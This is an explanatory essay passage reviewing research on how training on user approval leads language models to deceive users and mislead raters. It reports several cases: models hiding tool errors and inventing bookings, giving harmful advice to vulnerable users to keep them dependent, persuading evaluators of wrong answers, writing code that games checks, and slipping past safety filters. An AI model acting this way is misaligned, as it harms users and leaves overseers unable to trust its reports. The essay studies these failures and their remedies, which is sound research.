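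### Safety data, filters and standard tests

A developer would probably try to train such behaviour away. Williams and colleagues first added examples to the training data from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two collections of human preferences about safe answers. This made little difference, even when the added examples were 75% of the data.

They also tried using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each update. They tested a plain instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the conversations that passed were much milder than the model's usual output, so the model had learned to be harmful from borderline cases that the judge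 had let through.

In booking assistance, the filter changed the form of the deception. One simulated user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the original model mentioned a technical problem. After training on ratings alone, the model invented dates and a price of $50. After training with the filter, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying any tickets. The judge's input included the tool's error message, and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still passed many answers that hid the error. The filter had removed the obvious lies, and the best-rated of the remaining answers steered the user away from the failed booking.

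The trained models also took two standard sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. The quiz test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the model's answers. The feedback test measures how much a user's remarks about a poem, argument or solution change the model's assessment of it. The toxicity score is the probability that at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

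| Model | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Two of the three test scores rose by about half when every user was vulnerable, but the tests did not detect the model that targeted 2% of users. The model trained with added safety data scored better than the original on all three tests but was still harmful in therapy-talk. None of these tests includes the kind of user who triggers the behaviour. A developer with access to the training conversations can look for it there, and the judge recognized the blatant cases in therapy-talk and political-questions. An outside evaluator usually lacks that access.

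### What the models wrote before answering

Williams and colleagues also asked a therapy-talk model to write out its reasoning in a scratchpad that the user does not see. In the model's training, 10% of users had been vulnerable. That training had not included a scratchpad, so no ratings had directly shaped this text.

The model's reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. For a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine, whose notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it included "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". When the notes instead described him as willing to examine his addiction, the same model planned to warn him about relapse. In an extreme version, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took the drug. The model advised against taking it in one of 20 attempts,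 the only case the researchers found in which writing out its reasoning led the model away from harmful advice.

Read literally, these passages describe plans to influence a particular person. The instructions repeatedly pressed the model to name its deepest motive, which may have led it to make one up, and earlier research had found that a model's written reasoning may not match the process behind its answer. Williams and colleagues think the clearest effect is "motivated reasoning", in which the model justifies whatever training rewarded. The examples they print focus on the user's trust and dependence rather than on ratings.

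### How far the simulation carries

The researchers built these environments so that bad answers would be rewarded. The booking tool always failed, and harmful acts in the action-advice environment turned out to be enjoyable. The booking assistant's instructions stated that users would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it, although error messages in the examples also included an instruction not to give false information. In most environments the simulated user was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the Llama runs trained a model to please a copy of itself from before the training. The experiments show what a model can learn from such ratings, but they don't estimate how often this happens on a real service.

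Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. Such a minority plausibly exists, given how participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic advice, but it may be less consistent than the simulated one, or harder to recognize. The researchers did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they point to a parallel study in which human raters were misled about whether answers were correct. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. Such training could have contributed, but the cases do not establish that it did.

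Exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten turns did not show a significant increase in manipulation over runs of one or two turns, even though the model had more time to manipulate the user. Training was unstable at that length, so the result is only weak evidence about what better training methods would produce.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

The main objection to reading goals into such results comes from Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, who argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at those moments concern rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the robot later discovers the button, it will decide whether to press it based on the aims it already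 has. Pressing it would turn the robot into a button-presser and leave the rubbish on the floor, so the robot has a reason not to.

Turner also argues that training that selects for high reward need not produce systems that want reward. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet people mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If a system earns reward only by reaching a red object, training favors a desire to reach red objects as much as a desire for reward. On this view, a chatbot trained on approval might acquire only a warm manner and a few habits that accompanied good ratings, like the farewells in Meta's experiment.

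The reply is that a model can never lose reward by predicting what its rater will like. If one model aims at the truth and an equally able one works out what the rater will like, both earn the same when the rater is right, but the second earns more when the rater is mistaken, as in the used-car example. A fixed habit can match the second model only while all raters want the same thing, so a varied set of users gives an advantage to models that work out what each user wants. This doesn't guarantee that training will find such a model. Turner answers that timing matters, because aims that form early may limit how much later rewards can change the model. The experiments give reason not to rely on that, since Llama-3 had finished its safety training before it received any simulated ratings, yet departed from that training within a few rounds.

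Part of the dispute concerns the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes the state an agent acts to bring about from the measure of how well it did. During training, the rating is the measure. The state the model learns to bring about could be a pleased user, and Turner's own account makes that likely, because a pleased user plays the same role for a chatbot as binned rubbish does for the robot. His objection is therefore strongest against the prediction that a model will tamper with its scores. It is much weaker against the claim that an approval reward produces a goal over the asker, because that claim requires only that the model care about the asker's reaction.

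Turner has since revised part of his case in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He grants that language models learn about rewards and ratings during their first training on text, so later training can strengthen reasoning about them. He considers the pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a system that interferes with its reward and reliably prefers more reward to a finished task. He argues that almost all the behavior observed so far consists of models finding unintended ways to meet a specification, such as writing the expected test results into a program. Williams and colleagues likewise note that when Denison and colleagues led models step by step toward tampering with their own reward, the models did so only in very rare cases.

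Other evidence suggests that models do reason about their graders. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older systems, which found exploits by trial and error, with recent ones, which often reason about how they are being evaluated and deliberately take bad actions to score well. It cites an experiment by the research group Palisade in which language models cheated to win at chess. A reader commenting on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking"* takes a middle position, that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to solve "the task" but understand it as something closer to what earns reward than to what the person intended.

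A model that tries to satisfy its grader explains these observations better than one that repeats old habits. They don't establish that the model values reward for its own sake, because a model trying to pass the test would behave the same way. Chess also has a fixed result, whereas an asker's approval depends on the person. The closest evidence about askers is still Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of open- and closed-minded users, which doesn't settle what role training on ratings plays.

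## Raters who cannot check the answer

In the experiments with simulated users, false and harmful answers earned high ratings because the users liked them. A rater who wants only the truth can also reward a false answer. If she cannot tell which of two answers is correct, she has to pick the one that looks correct. The contractor in the used-car example was in this position. Training on such ratings produces answers that look correct, and whether they are also correct depends on how much the rater can check.

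### WebGPT and its references

In 2021 OpenAI tried to help raters by giving them evidence. *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, describes a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, followed links and saved quotations, then wrote an answer citing them. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Labelers compared pairs of answers together with their references, and OpenAI trained a reward model on their choices.

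The best version first learned to imitate people using the same browser. It then produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. With the citations removed, other contractors preferred them to the most upvoted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

WebGPT cited references because it is much easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. But the model chose the sources, and Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure gives it an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this, since WebGPT usually accepted a question's assumptions. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed,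 it answered that a wish can come true by the power of thought. WebGPT could only search and follow links, but they also considered a model that could fill in web forms. Such a model might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source, and reinforcement learning would probably strengthen that behaviour if it ever occurred.

The preference rates don't show how much of WebGPT's advantage came from accuracy. It gave more true answers than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, but the researchers did not directly measure its subtler fabrications on the Reddit questions, because labelers found such errors hard to spot. They also warn that citations made the answers seem more authoritative, so readers might trust the remaining errors too much.

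### Approval against correctness

To measure the gap between looking right and being right, researchers need questions whose answers they know but their raters do not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already established the correct answer. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage in front of them but only three minutes to decide. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and most people would need around fifteen minutes to read one.

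In the programming task, the model wrote programs to solve difficult problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

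Wen and colleagues trained two small models of about seven billion parameters each. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set. This reward matched human evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another, and better than true correctness did.

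| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

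Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The last column is the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it rose because the wrong outputs had become more convincing. In the second row, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

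Carelessness does not explain the errors. Evaluators of the reading task used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Most evaluators (71% to 90%, depending on the setting) made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people do not account for the result.

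According to the evaluators' comments, the model often undermined its own wrong answers before training, for example by defending one choice and then drifting to the other. After training, it argued consistently and made up or selected more persuasive evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because the model supported it with invented economic statistics. The model's programs also became more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training was clearly laid out and passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it usually failed the evaluator's first test.

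The trained model's programs passed tests that it had never seen. The model may have learned to predict what its evaluators would check. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the model to represent an evaluator, is that training rewarded programs for handling easy inputs and the evaluators happened to try easy inputs. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Their probe did little better than chance at identifying the RLHF-trained model's bad programs, although a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. One possible reason is that the RLHF-trained model did not internally represent its programs as wrong.

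As a check, the researchers also trained models with an accuracy-anchored reward, correctness itself. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose far less than it had under the approval-like rewards. But human approval barely increased, and it fell in one task. In the reading task, the reward did not depend on the quality of the explanations, so most of them were unconvincing and evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure.

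### A dispute over the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend this work but came to dispute part of it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut each story to about 480 tokens. When they used GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, it classified 86 to 88% of the cut stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The model being trained therefore usually lacked the information to work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognize a right answer because it was never given the story.

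Chandna and colleagues first used the Chatbot Arena reward and reproduced the original pattern, with the reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. The trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then supplied the full story to both models, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose.

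With the truncated stories back in use and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The fall in the original experiment therefore depended partly on the older model or on how the researchers prompted it. The missing text caused the much larger difference between chance and 72% accuracy.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters also lack the time to consult long documents. But their paper did not describe this limit and presented the set-up as standard practice. The reply is a reasonable argument for limiting what the reward model sees, but a weaker one for limiting what the model being trained sees, because a developer who wants correct answers would not normally hide the source from the system that has to give them.

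Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human evaluation, and their critique does not overturn the finding that human evaluators approved more wrong answers after the training. They question whether ordinary RLHF would produce a model with this effect, but they tested only one of the three settings, under a tight computing budget. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, and its 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code. Since most of the problems were complete, that experiment is now the better evidence that a model can learn to satisfy evaluators' checks without solving the task.

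### Scoring what seems to have happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of raters who see only part of what a system did and fill in the rest from their own beliefs. For example, when ChatGPT consults web pages before it answers, the user can rate the answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing those pages.

Let s be everything that happened in one run of the system, G(s) its true value to the rater, and O(s) the part she sees. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability she gives to s′ as the full story behind what she saw. Her score is then the value she expects given those beliefs:

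G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all possible runs s′

Ordinary RLHF treats this score as the true value. So it favours the policy with the highest average of G_obs, written J_obs, when the developer wants the policy with the highest average of G, written J. The rater can err in two directions:

- The overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which her score exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't.
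- The underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which her score falls short of the true value, or zero if it doesn't.

Lang and colleagues use overestimation and underestimation error to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy such as the truly best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's and it is truly worse. An overjustifying system gives up too much real performance to make its good work visible. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

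They prove that when what the rater sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, RLHF's preferred policy shows at least one of these failures whenever it and the truly best policy are not equally good by both measures. The reason is short. For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the left side is larger. That requires a larger E⁺ (deceptive inflation) or a smaller E⁻ (overjustification).

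In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant has already installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point. It can now stop or try to install a second package, CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure takes a further point from the rater because she dislikes being uninformed. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver.

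Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and a rater who sees no mention of CUDA thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped or hid a failure. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, but she scores it as an even chance of −5 and 1, or −2. Hiding errors therefore has an average true value of 0.5 · 11 + 0.5 · (−5) = 3.0, but her average score for it is 0.5 · 11 + 0.5 · (−2) = 4.5. For logging errors openly, the true value and her score are both 3.5. The last two columns of the table give a second case, with a 10% chance of success and a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

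| After installing the driver, the assistant | True value, even chance | Apparent value, even chance | True value, 10% chance | Apparent value, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF selects the assistant that hides its errors, which is deceptive inflation. With these values, the rater would prefer open logging only if she were more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure. In the second case she is that sure. The assistant should stop, but stopping looks to her like a cover-up, so RLHF selects the assistant that attempts an installation that will almost certainly fail, where she can see it. This is overjustification.

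### Why an honest rater still creates the incentive

This rater scores each run by its value as she understands it and does not want flattery, but the assistant still gains by controlling what she believes. Suppose the installation has failed and the error message is hidden. If she instead held the belief that a visible error would have produced, her score would fall from −2 to −4, even though nothing on the computer had changed. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, the assistant therefore has a control incentive over her belief about what happened.

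Careful instructions do not remove this incentive. A developer can tell raters to reward only correct answers, and they can try hard to comply, but the reward still depends on which answers they believe are correct. At best, instructions ensure that nothing else in a rater's mind affects the reward. Flattering her tastes would then earn no reward, but a false citation would still earn as much as a true one she found equally convincing.

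The incentive can favour clarity as well as deception, because a correct answer earns more approval if the rater can see that it is correct. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness lost some of this benefit, because nothing in their reward encouraged a good explanation.

For a question-answering AI, the theory probably understates the problem. Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on what happened. They set aside systems that report on their own results, such as an assistant that manages someone's savings and assures her they are growing. A question-answering AI does little besides report. Most of what its rater sees is text the system chose, and WebGPT also chose which sources the rater would see.

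### Better-equipped raters

One possible remedy is for developers to give raters more time, expertise and information. In theory, a rater who sees everything that matters gives each run its true value. WebGPT also supports this approach, since its labelers had sources to consult and its answers were more truthful than GPT-3's.

However, a developer could spend a good deal on better checking without changing what training selects. In the even-chance example, suppose the rater sees the complete record in a share q of cases and keeps her old beliefs in the rest. Her average score is then 4.5 − 1.5q for hiding errors and 3.5 for logging them. Checking half the runs halves the error in her scores, but hiding errors still scores higher. Logging them scores higher only if she checks more than two thirds of the runs.

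Chandna and colleagues' repaired experiment comes closest to testing the reply, and its result is encouraging. But they gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training at once. Without the story, the model could not have answered reliably even for a perfect judge, so we cannot credit the rise to 72% to better judging alone. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' skill or time. To settle the matter, an experiment would need to keep a capable model fixed, vary only what its raters could check, and measure how many wrong answers the raters still approved.

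Cost limits the use of better raters. Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers because several people had read each passage without a time limit, or because programmers had written full sets of tests. They consider such checking too expensive for training at scale. Whether a rater is skilled enough also depends on the system's ability. In three minutes, a rater may catch an argument that contradicts itself, as the untrained model's often did, but miss a consistent one with invented statistics.

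Developers could instead try to correct for what the rater didn't see. Lang and colleagues trained with a known model of the rater's beliefs in four small test cases, and in three of them found the truly best policy, which ordinary RLHF had missed. They attribute one of the three to luck. The method requires knowing what each rater believes when she sees a given output, and even that may not be enough. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so no number of ratings can show how much the rater values each case separately. A rater who knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly from that would not be fooled on average, though Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. She would take silence from an assistant that always hides its errors as proof of failure, and her ratings would give hiding its true value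 of 3.0.

Other proposals use AI to inform the rater. Nakano and colleagues suggest debate, in which models look for evidence for and against a claim. Lang and colleagues suggest letting the rater question the system about the parts of its work she could not see, which helps only if she can get honest replies.

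## Choosing answers by predicted approval: Christiano's approval-directed agent

Better-equipped raters still score an answer after reading it, so the system still gains by choosing answers for their effect on the rater. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed another way to use human judgement. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on the wiki Arbital, describes an AI that predicts how a person would judge each possible action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating, without trying to cause a good rating. This removes a question-answering AI's reason to influence the overseer beforehand, but not the pressure toward persuasive text.

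### Arthur's procedure

Christiano calls the AI Arthur and the person Hugh. For each available action a, Arthur estimates r(a), the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[r(a)].

Hugh is the overseer, but he rarely sees Arthur's actions, so overseeing takes little of his time. Arthur can predict what Hugh would think of an action after considering it for several hours, with assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight, although nobody could give every real decision that much thought. The hypothetical Hugh is under none of the time pressure that Wen and colleagues' evaluators faced.

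By construction, Arthur's actions get higher ratings than any other procedure's would, but they may not be the best actions. A chess program that aims to win can play a move whose point no human sees, whereas Arthur plays moves that Hugh thinks are good. According to Christiano, Arthur's performance is limited by whichever of the two is less capable, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. Christiano hopes to raise this limit in stages, for example by having Arthur advise Hugh or oversee a more capable successor.

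Arthur's choices also depend on how Hugh uses the rating scale. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is 99% sure that a bridge will hold and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives a rating of c to needless caution, meaning staying put when the bridge would have held, the expected rating for staying put rises to 0.99c + 0.01, and Arthur stays only if c is above about 0.99. Christiano therefore advises Hugh to punish a disastrous crossing severely and needless caution only slightly, and to reserve high ratings for crossings that Arthur knew were safe. If Arthur's job is to answer questions, the same choice of scale determines whether he tells someone that a mushroom is edible when he is 99% sure.

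### Predicted approval and caused approval

An agent that acts to cause high ratings behaves differently. If it could slip Hugh a drug that makes him approve of everything, it would predict high ratings from doing so and use the drug. Arthur would instead predict what Hugh, as he is now, thinks of being drugged.

Christiano describes several ways to define the prediction. If an AI can assign a probability to any English sentence, the prediction can be defined by a question: what rating from 0 to 1 would Hugh give action a if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide? Arthur asks this question about every action. Because the question is about a hypothetical Hugh, drugging the real one would not change the answer.

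In the version that learns from examples, Arthur keeps a statistical model of its future observations and of approval_T(a), the approval of action a at time T. Hugh may enter an approval value for any action at any time, including actions Arthur did not take, and Arthur updates its model. A clever enough Arthur works out that approval_T(a) is whatever value Hugh will enter later. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that plans to maximize its future reward, would try to control such entries. Christiano writes that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", because it only predicts them and takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

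He adds that the prediction depends on what Arthur expects itself to do, since that affects what Hugh will enter. With invented numbers, let an unaltered Hugh rate an honest action 0.8 and a manipulative one 0.1, and let a manipulated Hugh rate them 0.8 and 1.0. If Arthur thinks it will choose manipulation with probability p, its predicted approval for manipulation is

0.1 · (1 − p) + 1.0 · p = 0.1 + 0.9p

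This exceeds 0.8 only if p is above about 0.78. An Arthur that expects to be honest therefore stays honest, but one that came to expect manipulation would manipulate, confirming its own expectation. Training data could create that expectation if Hugh rates actions after they happen, because the data would then include top ratings for every manipulation that worked. Christiano would not use this version where the stakes are high. Developers can avoid the problem by having Hugh rate each action before it is carried out, or by asking him about actions the system did not take, as in the later proposal called decoupled approval.

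### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

An agent wireheads when it raises its own reward signal instead of doing the task. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, uses the term in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) to place Christiano's proposal among other designs. A standard reinforcement learner predicts its future reward and acts to maximize it, so it gains by hacking whatever supplies the reward. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. An observation-utility agent avoids it by judging plans with its current utility function. A plan to rewrite that function to return enormous numbers scores badly because the current function assigns no value to the change.

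The hard problem arises when an agent's utility function refers to a human, for example to how much the human likes the result. The agent then leaves its own code alone but gains by changing what the human likes. An approval-directed agent uses the human's present judgement instead of a utility function. It would change the human only if he approved of the plan beforehand, and he usually won't.

| Design | What judges a plan | Plan to rewrite the reward or utility function | Plan to brainwash the human |
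|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | Predicted future reward | Scores well | Scores well |
| Observation-utility agent that values human satisfaction | Its present utility function | Scores badly | Scores well |
| Approval-directed agent | The present human's predicted judgement | Scores badly | Scores badly |

Demski points out that a developer who instead punishes each attempt at manipulation can't list all the attempts in advance, and the list has to grow as the agent becomes more capable. Changing what judges the plan deals with the whole class at once. In his account, the developer must still trust a learned model of the human's judgement, and an agent that doesn't plan ahead for approval has to compete with systems that do.

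### When the action is an answer

Describing an action is usually separate from carrying it out. A robot, for example, can describe a day's work to Hugh in one sentence and then do it. Christiano relies on this separation in *Abstract approval-direction*, another essay on Arbital. If the system learns from real ratings, it has an incentive to manipulate only when it shows an action to a human, not when it carries the action out. Christiano concedes that the system will then optimize the actions it shows, to the point where "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment", and that some safety researchers consider this fatal to the approach.

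For an answerer, there is no such separation, because the action is a text and carrying it out means that somebody reads it. To predict Hugh's rating, Arthur has to model Hugh reading the text, so the procedure searches for the text with the best effect on a modelled reader. If the asker thinks much like Hugh, the text will affect the asker similarly.

Everitt and colleagues' path test gives a split verdict here. No path runs from Arthur's answer through the real Hugh's mind to the score, so Arthur has no control incentive over him. Inside the prediction, however, the old chain survives:

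answer → modelled Hugh's beliefs and feelings → predicted rating

Keep the text the same but give the modelled Hugh the beliefs that a different text would have produced, and the score changes.

Arthur therefore gains nothing by making Hugh more trusting today so that he will rate tomorrow's answers higher, by turning him against other sources of information, or by replacing difficult askers with easy ones. The design still selects for answers that persuade Hugh during a single evaluation, but giving him longer to consider each answer weakens this effect. If Hugh were the man with the knocking car and had a few hours, he might ring a garage, and he would then rate the false reassurance that pleased him at first below other answers. But answers that still persuaded him after those hours would keep their advantage.

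How much this matters depends on how many answers Arthur considers. Suppose one candidate answer in ten is true and clear, and Hugh would rate it 0.8, while one in a million is false but so well made that he would rate it 0.95. If Arthur searches 20 candidates, there is an 88% chance of finding a true, clear answer and almost no chance of finding a false one of this kind. With ten million candidates, Arthur will almost certainly find such a false answer and choose it because it is higher-rated.

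WebGPT already used Arthur's procedure when it chose the best-scored of 64 answers, though the scores predicted the approval of a busy contractor rather than a thoughtful Hugh. Shapira and colleagues saw the same effect from longer searches when reward models favoured agreement.

### Christiano's four replies

Christiano takes up this worry in *In defense of maximization*. He imagines a system that usually acts without review, but whose overseer reviews a small share of its actions before it takes them. The system chooses each action to get the highest approval if that action is reviewed. Approval is only a proxy for good consequences, and the two are most likely to differ at the extremes. The highest-rated action might be one that the overseer misunderstands, or one whose supporting argument exploits human weaknesses. In an extreme case, merely displaying the action might take over the computer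 used to review it, and the approval signal with it. An approval maximizer searches for such actions. Christiano offers four reasons to be less worried.

Christiano first replies that the overseer approves actions rather than outcomes. An AI that maximizes some measure of the world's future can satisfy it in many unintended ways, such as the forced smiles that worried Yudkowsky. An approval-directed agent can go wrong only through deliberate misunderstandings and attacks on the overseer, which he thinks are less troubling and easier to prevent. This helps substantially with a robot or an investment program, but less with a question-answering AI, because most of the worry about such an AI was already that it would write texts that readers misunderstand.

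Hugh can also get help from AI systems about as capable as Arthur. They can raise the best objections or correct Hugh's reasoning, or two of them can defend rival proposals while he moderates. Such help suits question answering well, since another AI may check in a second a citation that would take Hugh an hour. But it depends on the helpers reporting the faults they find. If they too choose their words by predicted approval, Hugh has to judge between persuasive texts. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper when the helper's output directly supplies the main system's training signal, and less likely when the two are largely independent. Arthur's case is close to the first. If Hugh relies on a helper's verdict, Arthur's search for answers Hugh will approve of is also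 a search for answers the helper misjudges. The filter in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment failed in this way.

Help during the review comes too late if displaying a text compromises the computer. For such cases, Christiano would have slightly weaker AIs look for holes in the rating process beforehand. That should work fairly well for software, because a programmer can fix a hole permanently, and the developer of a question-answering AI can allow only plain text. Hugh's own weaknesses are harder to fix. A weaker AI can warn him about invented statistics and appeals to his vanity, but not about a technique that only a stronger AI would think of.

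Christiano's remaining reply is that Hugh's predicted judgement should also govern how Arthur thinks. While looking for a highly rated answer, an AI might consider wording that hides a weak point, and Hugh would not approve of that step. According to *Approval directed agents*, an Arthur organized this way would not exploit errors in Hugh's ratings, even when that would get its answers higher ratings. Predicting Hugh's judgement itself takes computation, which a further prediction could govern, but this regress has to stop somewhere. Christiano hopes it will stop at routines weaker than Hugh.

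If this worked, it would remove the selection for persuasion itself, whereas the helpers can only try to catch its results. It is also the least developed part of the proposal. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considers two ways to score an internal decision. The developer can use V(a), the overseer's considered approval of the final action, or a separate function V_i that ranks the options at that step. Only V_i lets Hugh reject a dishonest step that leads to a well-rated answer. But backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, works back from the final score to every internal weight. Christiano treats backpropagation as a set of simple heuristics for V_i, and he grants that if these heuristics are too crude, the system ends up optimizing V(a).

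Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several doubts that the distinction can hold. One is that nobody has given the mathematics such an agent would use, so it may "reduce to something like argmax", meaning it would simply take the highest-scoring option, with the same problems as before. Hugh would also need an accurate view of the steps, which a model's written reasoning may not give him.

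Christiano concludes that he has no credible, concrete scenario in which maximizing approval is especially dangerous, though he would be more comfortable with a system that did not use its ingenuity to exploit its users. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment has since provided a modest example of such a scenario, but it does not refute him, because the evaluators had little time and no AI to help them.

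### A planner at odds with its evaluator

A broader objection applies to any system that aims to find whatever its evaluator scores highly. Every evaluator makes mistakes, and such a system will choose an option that the evaluator overrates as readily as one that deserves its high score. The developer therefore builds a planner that can score well by exploiting the evaluator's errors, and must then protect the evaluator from it.

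Suppose one mechanic wants the car to run and another wants the customer to believe that it runs. If both have ordinary skill, both will usually repair the car, since that is the easiest way to convince the customer. But only the second has a reason to study how customers judge cars, and as he gets better at persuasion, repairing the car becomes one option among many. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* applies the same reasoning to an AI that picks future worlds for a human to approve. A world optimized to seem good would be full of signs of happiness, but people who really are happy don't spend their days announcing it to a possible observer. Likewise, the answer that looks most honest may be made up of sentences chosen to make it look honest.

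The objection is sound but incomplete without an alternative. A system that cared about the car would also choose its plans using an internal model, and errors in that model could mislead it too. It would have no reason to look for errors to exploit, which is a real advantage. But developers would have to train it with somebody's evaluations, and nobody has shown how to ensure that it learns to care about the car rather than the evaluation.

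Christiano argues more broadly that rough predictions of approval are enough to avoid disaster. In an essay on act-based agents, his term for systems that follow what their users want done in the short term, he says that even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of being killed. He expects that an agent with a somewhat wrong model of its user would still ask what to do and refrain from manipulation, and that the user could correct it over time. He reports Yudkowsky's objection that the system might learn that people approve of whatever maximizes "utility", under a subtly wrong notion of utility, and then do something irreversible. Christiano answers that this would be an obviously bad prediction of human approval, and that a capable predictor should at least be unsure of it.

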